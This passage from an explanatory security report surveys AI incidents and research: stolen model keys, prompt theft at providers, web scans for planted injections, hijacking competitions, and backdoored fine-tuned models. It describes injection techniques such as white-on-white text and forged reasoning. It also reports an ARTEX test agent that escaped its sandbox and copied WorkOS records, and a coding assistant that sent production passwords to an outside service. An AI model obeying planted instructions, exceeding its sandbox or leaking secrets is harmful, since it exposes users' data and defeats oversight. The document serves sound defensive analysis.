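Several users said they had found unauthorised charges there, ranging from about €200 to $1,700. The Hacker News notes that these charges are self-reported and that OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. OpenCode linked the breach to distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model, but gave no evidence.

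Railway, another hosting platform, published much firmer figures, estimating unauthorised use of its customers' model keys at $740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The intruder decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces and took tokens for linked accounts, including GitHub accounts, from 1,852 users. Railway's database logs recorded queries for variables with names matching AI providers' keys. These queries are unusually good evidence that the intruder was looking for AI keys, because the database records a query whether or not the intruder uses the result.

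The intruder exploited a flaw in Railway's build system and took a credential meant for storing finished programs. An internal system wrongly accepted that credential for other purposes, which exposed Railway's source code. The intruder found a configuration mistake in the code and used it to reach a machine that could decrypt customers' variables. A tighter check on the stolen credential could have stopped the attack well before the intruder reached a customer's key.

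Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) records a faster discovery. Wiz sent the hosting company a threat alert at 11:43 UTC on 30 October, and engineers were reviewing it a minute later. At 13:40, Northflank told its customers to replace their environment variables immediately. Its next update told them to assume the intruder had decrypted every variable. By 15:12, several users had confirmed that someone was using their AI keys, so the warning came too late for at least some of them.

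As at Vercel, the variables could contain credentials besides model keys. A day later, Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). Given that uncertainty, Northflank's broad warning was probably the right choice. Replacing a safe key takes a customer some work, but a stolen key left active can cost thousands of dollars within hours.

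Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers' applications, disclosed a breach on 1 November. Allam (2026) writes in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker accessed the environment variables of some customer organisations, and that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the account owners. He does not explain how Trigger.dev discovered the attack or say whether anyone had used the stolen credentials.

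### What happened to two stolen keys

Read and McCarthy of Wiz tracked the use of two companies' keys after one of the platform breaches. Both keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and the breached platform's servers had previously used them heavily. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone made one call with each key from a home internet address, as part of a quick check of keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

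On the fourth day, the attacker tested which models the first key could use and what limits applied, then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, about 90% of which succeeded. The key's permissions let the attacker spread the calls across Amazon's regions, so Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6% of them. The second key had tighter restrictions, but after seven days it received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz put the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices.

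The victims had days to act before the expensive use of their keys began. The test calls were too few and too small to exceed a limit on call volume, but the first came from an address unconnected to the platform. An alert on any new source address could have caught it, as it could have caught the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Google also describes a group that tested keys with requests too small to trigger its victims' alerts, so this caution seems common among key thieves.

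### WorkOS: the same tool, a different culprit

WorkOS sells login systems to software companies. On 30 October it noticed unusually many queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal tool used by its sales staff. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) said that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework and that such tools are increasingly used in real intrusions.

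Four days after that notice, WorkOS published a different explanation. According to its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher had come forward and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been testing AI models with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which agents look for and exploit weaknesses, and an agent had escaped its test environment. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm compared the researcher's evidence with the company's logs and confirmed the account.

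The agent didn't need much skill because the tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable password intended for developers' own machines, and had no limit on the number of requests. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk five days later. WorkOS found out only after the copying had finished, when an employee noticed the high usage.

The agent took business contact details, customers' account histories, information about how they used WorkOS products, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. It did not steal computing power or model keys. The researcher says they deleted everything and shared it with nobody. The forensics firm confirmed who was behind the intrusion, but WorkOS cites only the researcher's statement as evidence of the deletion.

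The case shows the risk of identifying an attacker by their tools. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, make the same point about ARTEX, which has hundreds of modified copies and many unrelated users. They also report twenty more related incidents in about three weeks of November. Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, has found no single vulnerability or attacker behind the October breaches, so its running count is better evidence of a trend than of one campaign.

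### From a stolen key to an altered extension

Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered on 6 October that a criminal group had stolen account information, billing information and secrets, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Later that month, attackers broke into the company's development machines and obtained datasets and other AI-related data.

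One stolen secret was a key belonging to Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), the key gave access to a storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks, not to computing power. The attacker copied records of coding-agent sessions from the storage area, mostly from 2025, and some contained credentials that nobody had removed.

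Those credentials gave the attacker access to several of Cursor's internal services. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place an altered copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. The altered extension tried to install an SSH backdoor on users' computers. At most 5,000 users received the extension, but Cursor has not said how many computers the backdoor reached.

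Cursor's customers therefore faced a risk from an AI hosting company they may never have heard of. The attacker could move from that company to Cursor because old agent sessions contained working credentials. Any company that keeps such sessions for testing or training runs the same risk.

### Prompts stolen on arrival

A prompt can contain much more than a user's question. The bicycle shop's software sends the model the whole context at each step, including Ruth's record, so one stolen request from the end of a task can contain almost everything the agent has read. A coding agent's requests may include source code and any password the agent found in a file.

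OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many outside AI model providers. On 22 November 2026 it said it had dropped three of them after the security company Dragos showed that intruders had been copying prompts at those providers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. None of the providers knew about the thefts until the researchers told them.

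Dragos found the thefts with canaries, which are unique web links and credentials whose only purpose is to reveal when someone uses them. Between July and November, it put them in about two million prompts. The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Each had been sent in only one request to one provider, so when someone tried a key, the researchers knew which request the thief must have read.

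The attacker tested some keys within hours, listed stored files, searched for more secrets and tried to create new accounts. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. The prompts planted as bait travelled alongside real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attacker copied those too.

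Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, under which a provider promises not to store the prompt after answering it. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The provider normally has to receive the prompt in readable form to answer it, and an intruder on its servers can copy it then, even if the provider keeps its promise.

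Confidential computing, which is designed to hide data even from the company that runs the server, is also vulnerable to flaws in the software that runs inside it. In November, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software that ran the models inside the protected area of NEAR AI's confidential computing service. NEAR AI said the attacker could have watched requests during processing, including confidential ones, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

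Dragos also found that prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI computing, sellers offered models at the lowest prices and recorded the requests that came through. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked against data collection or retention. Opening a link doesn't by itself prove that the lab stored the prompt. But someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, so at least that prompt, or a copy of it, had been kept after the request.

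OpenRouter also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 model endpoints, the addresses it sends requests to, and notified customers who might be affected. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Even a gateway that chooses its providers more carefully cannot see whether someone is copying traffic inside their systems.

The customer can't either, because its own logs show a normal request and a normal answer. If the prompt contained an AWS key, a thief's use of it will appear in the customer's AWS logs, and the customer can revoke the key. But the shop can't revoke Ruth's address and order history if those were in the prompt, and it may never learn that anyone took them.

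## Scans of the web, workplace records and surveys

Demonstrations and breaches show what attackers can do, but not how often companies face such attacks. To help estimate that, researchers have searched the web for planted instructions and looked at what criminals sell to each other. Some data also leaks without an attacker, and monitoring agents at work can reveal these leaks. Surveys provide companies' own accounts.

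### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web, including blogs and forums. The archive skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it has little social media. It also lacks private emails and support tickets, which carried the attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and ServiceNow.

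Google first searched for common injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted such phrases to explain them. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

Many of the remaining injections were harmless. Some authors played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Others wanted assistants to include useful context in summaries, promote their business or leave their site alone. On one site, the author tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

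Google classed attempts at theft and destruction as malicious. Only a small number of the prompt injections it found were meant to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes instructions to collect network addresses and credentials and email them to the attacker. Google thought the author of the example it published was running an experiment. Other pages contained instructions for agents to delete all the user's files, which Google considered unlikely to work. Google found few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

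The search method may partly explain this low sophistication. Google acknowledges that its search for stock phrases could miss unusual wording. Such a search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI.

Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, but Google did not publish the starting count. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The smaller rise could easily be chance, or one person adding the same text to eight pages. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which matters if one snapshot has many more pages than another. The figure is weak evidence that attackers are becoming more interested, and it doesn't show how common their attacks are.

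### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the count that Google's report lacks. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after grouping similar ones and reviewing them, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

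This is about eight pages per million, from only 285 hosts, or one host in 87,000. Both rates are lower bounds because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and text inside images. It would also miss sites that show their instructions to AI agents but not to ordinary crawlers.

A single site can greatly increase the page count. One template, a request for a story on a given subject, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 220, or 1.8%, although this route most resembles the GitHub demonstration, in which a stranger wrote on someone else's project.

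To learn more about what the people who wrote the injections wanted, the researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these by searching directly for the phrases, so the added injections can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The table covers all 15,387 injections, and its rows add up to more than that because some injections had more than one purpose.

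| Purpose | Typical instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce random numbers or endless repetition | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Don't reuse this text or these personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI visitors | Include a certain word in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise a product or treat this page as the authority | 1,521 | 139 |
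| Data theft | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to obtain data. Nine were requests for the system prompt, and four were for other secrets.

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had injections of both kinds. Many site owners probably wanted to spoil the results of AI companies that collect their text without permission. A company whose agent reads such a page may get a useless summary, but the site owner was not trying to steal the company's customer records.

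The injections also varied in how long they lasted. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection. But about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January 2026, some because a listing had expired or a form had changed. Differences between two snapshots can therefore come from routine website changes as well as new attacks.

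### What security companies found on live sites

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for injections in the company's monitoring data. It describes twelve cases and gives percentages for the whole collection, but not the number of pages in it. Attempts to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6%, and attempts to destroy data 14.2%. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, harmful commands, the closest category to data destruction, made up about 1%. The two studies define their categories differently, and a security company's data probably contains more suspicious sites than a general archive of the web.

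Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, so it labels a hidden instruction to delete an agent's database "critical" whether or not any agent could carry it out. This is reasonable for ranking possible harm, but readers could mistake a list of critical cases for a list of serious incidents.

Unit 42's most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, using tiny type, invisible characters, several languages and code that assembled the text after the page loaded. Unit 42 titled this section of its report "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad checker.

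Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four stock phrases. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had listed the same page, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice.

Several of Sewani's examples look more like jokes than attacks, though he says the attackers are "actively" using these methods as weapons. One page contains instructions to write a poem about corn, another contains instructions to mention cows repeatedly, and a third has hidden text labelled "AI funnies". Sewani treats a page with a request for an API key as attempted theft, but it could be a puzzle, because it also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

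He also argues that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. But people also copy phrases from blog posts, and Forcepoint had searched for those same few phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, but say their data does not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

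### How many agents obeyed

A scan of web pages can't show whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction or had the tools and permissions to carry it out. It also doesn't show how many agents visited each page, and one page that many agents read could do more damage than thousands that no agent opens.

More than half of the injections in the full collection were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. An agent whose software extracts only the page text would never receive them. Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise affected pages, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs. However, those models had no tools they could use to do harm.

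A request for payment is easier to follow up, because a cryptocurrency wallet's transactions are often public. The security company Zscaler found a website that posed as the download page of a Python library. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the page contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ETH, a few dollars in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The site's pages were packed with keywords to rank higher in search results, so a coding agent looking for help might have found it without being sent a link.

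Zscaler examined the attacker's wallet and found some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The site was a real attempt at theft, but there is no confirmed victim. The wallet is better evidence than a count of pages because it helps show whether anyone paid, though it doesn't rule out that an agent paid through one of the attacker's other sites. Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten code repositories tied to sites that used similar tricks. It suspects that the small sums were meant to stay within agents' spending limits. When Zscaler tested 26 models in its own sandbox, four made the payment.

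### Injection tools on criminal forums

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals on closed forums are also developing, refining and advertising ready-made tools and services that use indirect prompt injection. Some put the injected instructions in calendar invitations or combine them with malicious advertising. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*).

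The low price means a buyer doesn't need much money or the patience Aim Labs needed for EchoLeak. But an advertisement doesn't prove that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint expects organisations to see these techniques in the coming months, and Tarre says its research covers methods criminals might adopt, not attacks it has observed. As of August 2026, the reports on these tools had identified no confirmed victims.

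The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) says that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. As with Google's 32%, the report gives no starting number. The figure also combines three subjects, so the rise could come from criminals using agents themselves rather than from more interest in hijacking other people's.

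Over the same period, mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Bitsight thinks this is partly because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Counts of forum posts therefore measure only the discussion that researchers can read, and that discussion may change faster than the crimes themselves.

MONST3R-AI, a product on these forums, is an agent that looks for weaknesses in other people's systems. Its buyers supply stolen model keys, so the owners of the keys pay for the attacks. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a figure Bitsight could not verify. The agent attacks ordinary systems and does not need to hijack a victim's agent, although reports on criminal AI tools often discuss both kinds of attack.

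Forum members were also studying FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or add-on skills for AI agents. For now, these may be a greater threat to companies that connect their agents to outside tools, because they can infect a computer without having to manipulate a model.

### Passwords sent out without an attacker

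An agent can also leak secrets while doing what its user asked. NordLayer, which sells companies security software, including tools to monitor their AI use, observed one such case with its AI Scout product. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes how a quality assurance engineer had a coding assistant review proposed changes to a program. Under the project's written instructions, the assistant was to get an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code, from a configuration file.

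That file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's HR system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and its software sent the contents to an outside AI service.

The assistant needed only one line of the file, but its tool loaded the whole file into the model's context. When the assistant later worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords.

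The assistant wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. TechRadar's headline calls this a confession. The session records are much better evidence, because a model can describe its own actions wrongly and this warning came only after the data had leaked.

Nobody has reported misuse of these passwords. The AI service may have deleted them promptly, but the company no longer controlled where they were stored, and intruders have copied prompts held by AI providers. Keeping the GitLab token in its own file, or in a vault that returns one secret at a time, would have prevented the first ten exposures. Telling the assistant not to reveal passwords would have been less reliable, because it had to read the file to find the token.

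NordLayer's other case involved Confluence, a program for internal documentation. The company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading the pages. An employee, who may only have wanted to finish a task, asked whether a separate API token would work, and it did. The restriction didn't cover the token, so an administrator who reviewed only the MCP connection would have thought the assistant couldn't read the pages.

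NordLayer has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, and TechRadar names neither company. TechRadar also doesn't say how many sessions NordLayer monitored, so the two cases can't show how often agents leak secrets. The first case is still plausible, because many projects keep several passwords in one file and coding assistants commonly read whole files.

### What companies say in surveys

Surveys can cover incidents that never became public. For IBM's widely quoted *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one.

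IBM's 13% covers only organisations that had already had a breach of some kind. The share among companies in general could be much lower, although the figure is often quoted as if it applied to all of them. The study period also ended before the thefts through Drift and Context.ai.

IBM counted breaches of AI models and applications, a much broader category than hijacked agents. It could include data theft from an AI product through an ordinary software flaw or a compromised plug-in. IBM also asked about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, and 20% of the organisations reported a breach involving it. Such a breach can happen without an outside attack, for example when staff paste customer data into an unapproved chatbot.

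Of the organisations that reported a breach of their AI, 97% (about 76 of 78) said they had lacked proper access controls for it. This finding fits the Drift and GitHub cases, where access was broader than the task required. But the percentage alone doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches, because many companies without an AI breach may have lacked them too. Respondents who have just had a breach are also more likely to judge their earlier controls inadequate.

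Self-reports can undercount incidents because companies don't notice all of them. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer from Copilot, and a company that kept no record of prompts would have had little to search afterwards. Some respondents may also prefer not to admit an incident, even in confidence.

Survey figures can also be too high. A Drift customer might reasonably report an AI breach because the stolen tokens belonged to an AI chat product, while another customer with the same loss might call it a Salesforce breach. Someone who finds leaked data and knows that staff use chatbots may blame a chatbot without proof. IBM sells security and AI governance products, so it has a reason to ask about these risks and publicise high numbers, though not necessarily to invent them.

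A survey could miss most successful injections and still overstate the total number of AI breaches if enough companies counted ordinary intrusions into AI products as AI breaches.

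## Controlled experiments on hijacking

A company answering a survey may not know how many injections its agents have read, let alone how many worked. Researchers who plant the injections themselves know both numbers, so they can calculate an attack success rate. But the rate depends on the test, and another test of the same model can give a very different rate.

### How researchers build a test

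In a controlled hijacking experiment, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, some tools, and something to read that contains an attacker's instructions, then check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails. A message that looks like marketing contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent made the tool call to mark the email as read. A second check scores the agent's answer, and the attack counts as successful only if the answer gives the user no sign of what happened.

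AgentDojo, a well-known early test of this kind from 2024, paired everyday tasks in simulated applications with attackers' goals. It also measured whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that refuses to do anything cannot be hijacked but is useless.

AgentDojo's original scores are now mainly of historical interest. The original study tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*), and developers have since replaced them several times. A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated, because developers can train models to resist it while attackers invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that attacks adapted to a defence have broken defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Many newer scores therefore come from attacks written against recent models in public competitions.

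### A secret and a web page

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested the channel that ShadowLeak used in ChatGPT. They built an agent that could search a company's knowledge base and fetch web pages. The knowledge base contained a secret code for a fictional Project Alpha. The user asked the agent to summarize a blog post that contained instructions in white text on a white background. If the agent followed them, it looked up the code and sent it to the researchers' server in a web address.

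The researchers used 89 attack texts and made eleven altered versions of each, for example by translating it into Hindi or adding invisible characters. They tried each original and altered version once on every model, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 leaked the code in 72.4% of them, Qwen3 235B in 28.3% and Claude 3 Haiku in 6.0%. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it. Larger models were not consistently safer. The unaltered texts worked best on average, and some of the most successful had been public since 2023. The agent had no protection beyond the model's own training, so a product with filters might have leaked the code less often.

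A test with no successful attacks is reassuring only about similar attacks. Even for those, no successes in 1,068 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. A new kind of attack can succeed far more often. Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning to make their file-stealing attack succeed much more often, and GPT-5 nano was also among the models they attacked this way.

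In experiments with ordinary chat requests, the researchers gave models forged reasoning with either a plausible excuse for a harmful request or an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd excuses worked 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers kept the argument and removed the phrases typical of a model's own reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently responded much more to the style of the text than to its argument. Training a model to reject particular excuses may therefore leave this weakness in place.

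### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that its organisers called the largest public one to date. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Participants got every model to carry out every type of harmful behaviour in the test. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions (36.8% against 4.2%).

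The organisers counted about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, yet the paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%. It defines the rate by user session, not by attempt, which may explain the difference. The 27.1% is therefore not the chance that one hostile email would work.

Gray Swan AI also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. This time all the attacks were indirect and had to leave no trace in the agent's answer. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools such as email (4.8%) than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

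These rates leave out hijackings that the user could have noticed, even though an agent that emails out customer records has leaked them whether or not it mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on its answer. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% passed, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

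The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had first succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had first succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. These worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that runs its agents on several models therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the others.

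The competitions were only partly independent of the developers. AI companies helped sponsor both, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the 2026 paper, as did government testers from Britain and the United States. Participants in 2026 did not know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism less likely. Nobody from the large AI developers co-wrote the papers by Rall and colleagues or by Ye and colleagues, but the tests in those papers were much smaller.

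### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish test results for their models in documents called system cards. OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version of GPT-5.6. Attacks hidden in content that an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% on the other two versions, Terra and Luna. Anyone who saw only the direct-attack result would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

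Anthropic has published results for several models and types of agent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by Gray Swan, and VentureBeat covers the system cards for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. The Japanese news aggregator TechFeed summarises a newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government testers. The table also includes browser results from an Anthropic post.

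| Claude model and test | Attempts | Success rate | With added safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | – | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, browser | Share of all attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
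| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | – | TechFeed |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | – | TechFeed |

The rows mostly measure different things. Anthropic allowed its browser attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the 8.0% rate from individual attacks, so it is not comparable with the 63% rate after 100 attempts. Opus 4.8 seems to have been easier to hijack than Opus 4.6 in the coding tests, but Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker or a harder environment for Opus 4.8. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because both were tested on the newer benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the benchmark it replaced, which was built from the 2025 competition.

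The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, so it may depend on the safeguards in that software as well as the model, and an outside attacker with a new idea may get past both. Anthropic's figures are still useful because they separate the model's results from the effect of the filters around it and show what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

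### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of one in 100, an attacker who sends the bicycle shop 100 hostile tickets has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of hijacking its agent at least once.

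This formula roughly matches Anthropic's results for ten attempts but greatly overestimates failures for 100. Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, so the formula predicts failure in 38% of cases after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates on the benchmark were 33.6% and 63%. The formula also overestimates the failures of Opus 4.6 when operating a screen, where it predicts that an attacker will almost certainly succeed well before the 200th attempt.

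A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of all scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the other half had a 2% chance of success, the average would still be one success in 100 attempts. But after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have broken only about 43% of them, because more attempts don't help against the impossible half. Repeating nearly the same text adds little for a similar reason. A defender can also notice the failures and block the sender, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

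Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than independence would predict, because people learn from failed attempts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an automated attacker that rewrote its most promising attacks after every round of ten. It sent them directly to a model with three secrets in its system prompt, so the experiment did not test indirect injection. After 25 rounds, no defended version had leaked all three secrets. With more time, all five defences that relied on a single filter before the model or on wording in the prompt failed, after between 39 and 277 rounds.

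The model leaked almost nothing over long runs of attempts, then leaked everything. That alone doesn't prove the attacker was learning, since independent attempts with a very low success rate would look much the same. The individual attacks are better evidence. In one, the attacker asked for a program that would contain the system prompt and got only a fragment of it. The attacker then added a reason why the program needed the real secrets, and got nearly everything. Deep and colleagues had switched off the model's built-in safety filters for this part of the study. They work mostly for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind.

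Successful attacks can often be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has found one therefore has a higher chance of success than 0.5% against the next company using that model.

In a study by Serpa and colleagues, an AI agent steered by a human researcher tried to extract a secret from the system prompts of 363 models and succeeded with 296 of them, or 82%. The study counted a model as soon as it leaked once, however many attempts that took, so 82% is the share of models that leaked, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Companies should expect determined attackers to also treat a single leak as a success, however many attempts it takes.

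### Backdoors in the model's weights

All these attacks rely on text that a normal model reads. An attacker could instead distribute a model trained to steal data. Many developers fine-tune open models, which means training them further for a particular purpose, and publish the results. Two papers from 2026 show that fine-tuning can add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Both attacks require the victim to install the attacker's model and give it tools.

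*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal. The attacker publishes a model that seems to specialise in a subject, such as livestreaming, and runs a server that poses as a search service. An agent running the model must have one tool that reads stored user information and another that can contact outside addresses. When a question contains certain ordinary words, such as the names of two streaming programs, the model reads the stored information, encodes it and puts it in a web request to the attacker's server. It also answers the question, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

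Zhang and Pei trained backdoors into three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested them in a sandbox with invented user data. The models made the harmful pair of tool calls for more than 94% of questions containing the trigger words. When the trigger was at least two words long, they made those calls for no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested only their usefulness would probably not notice the backdoor.

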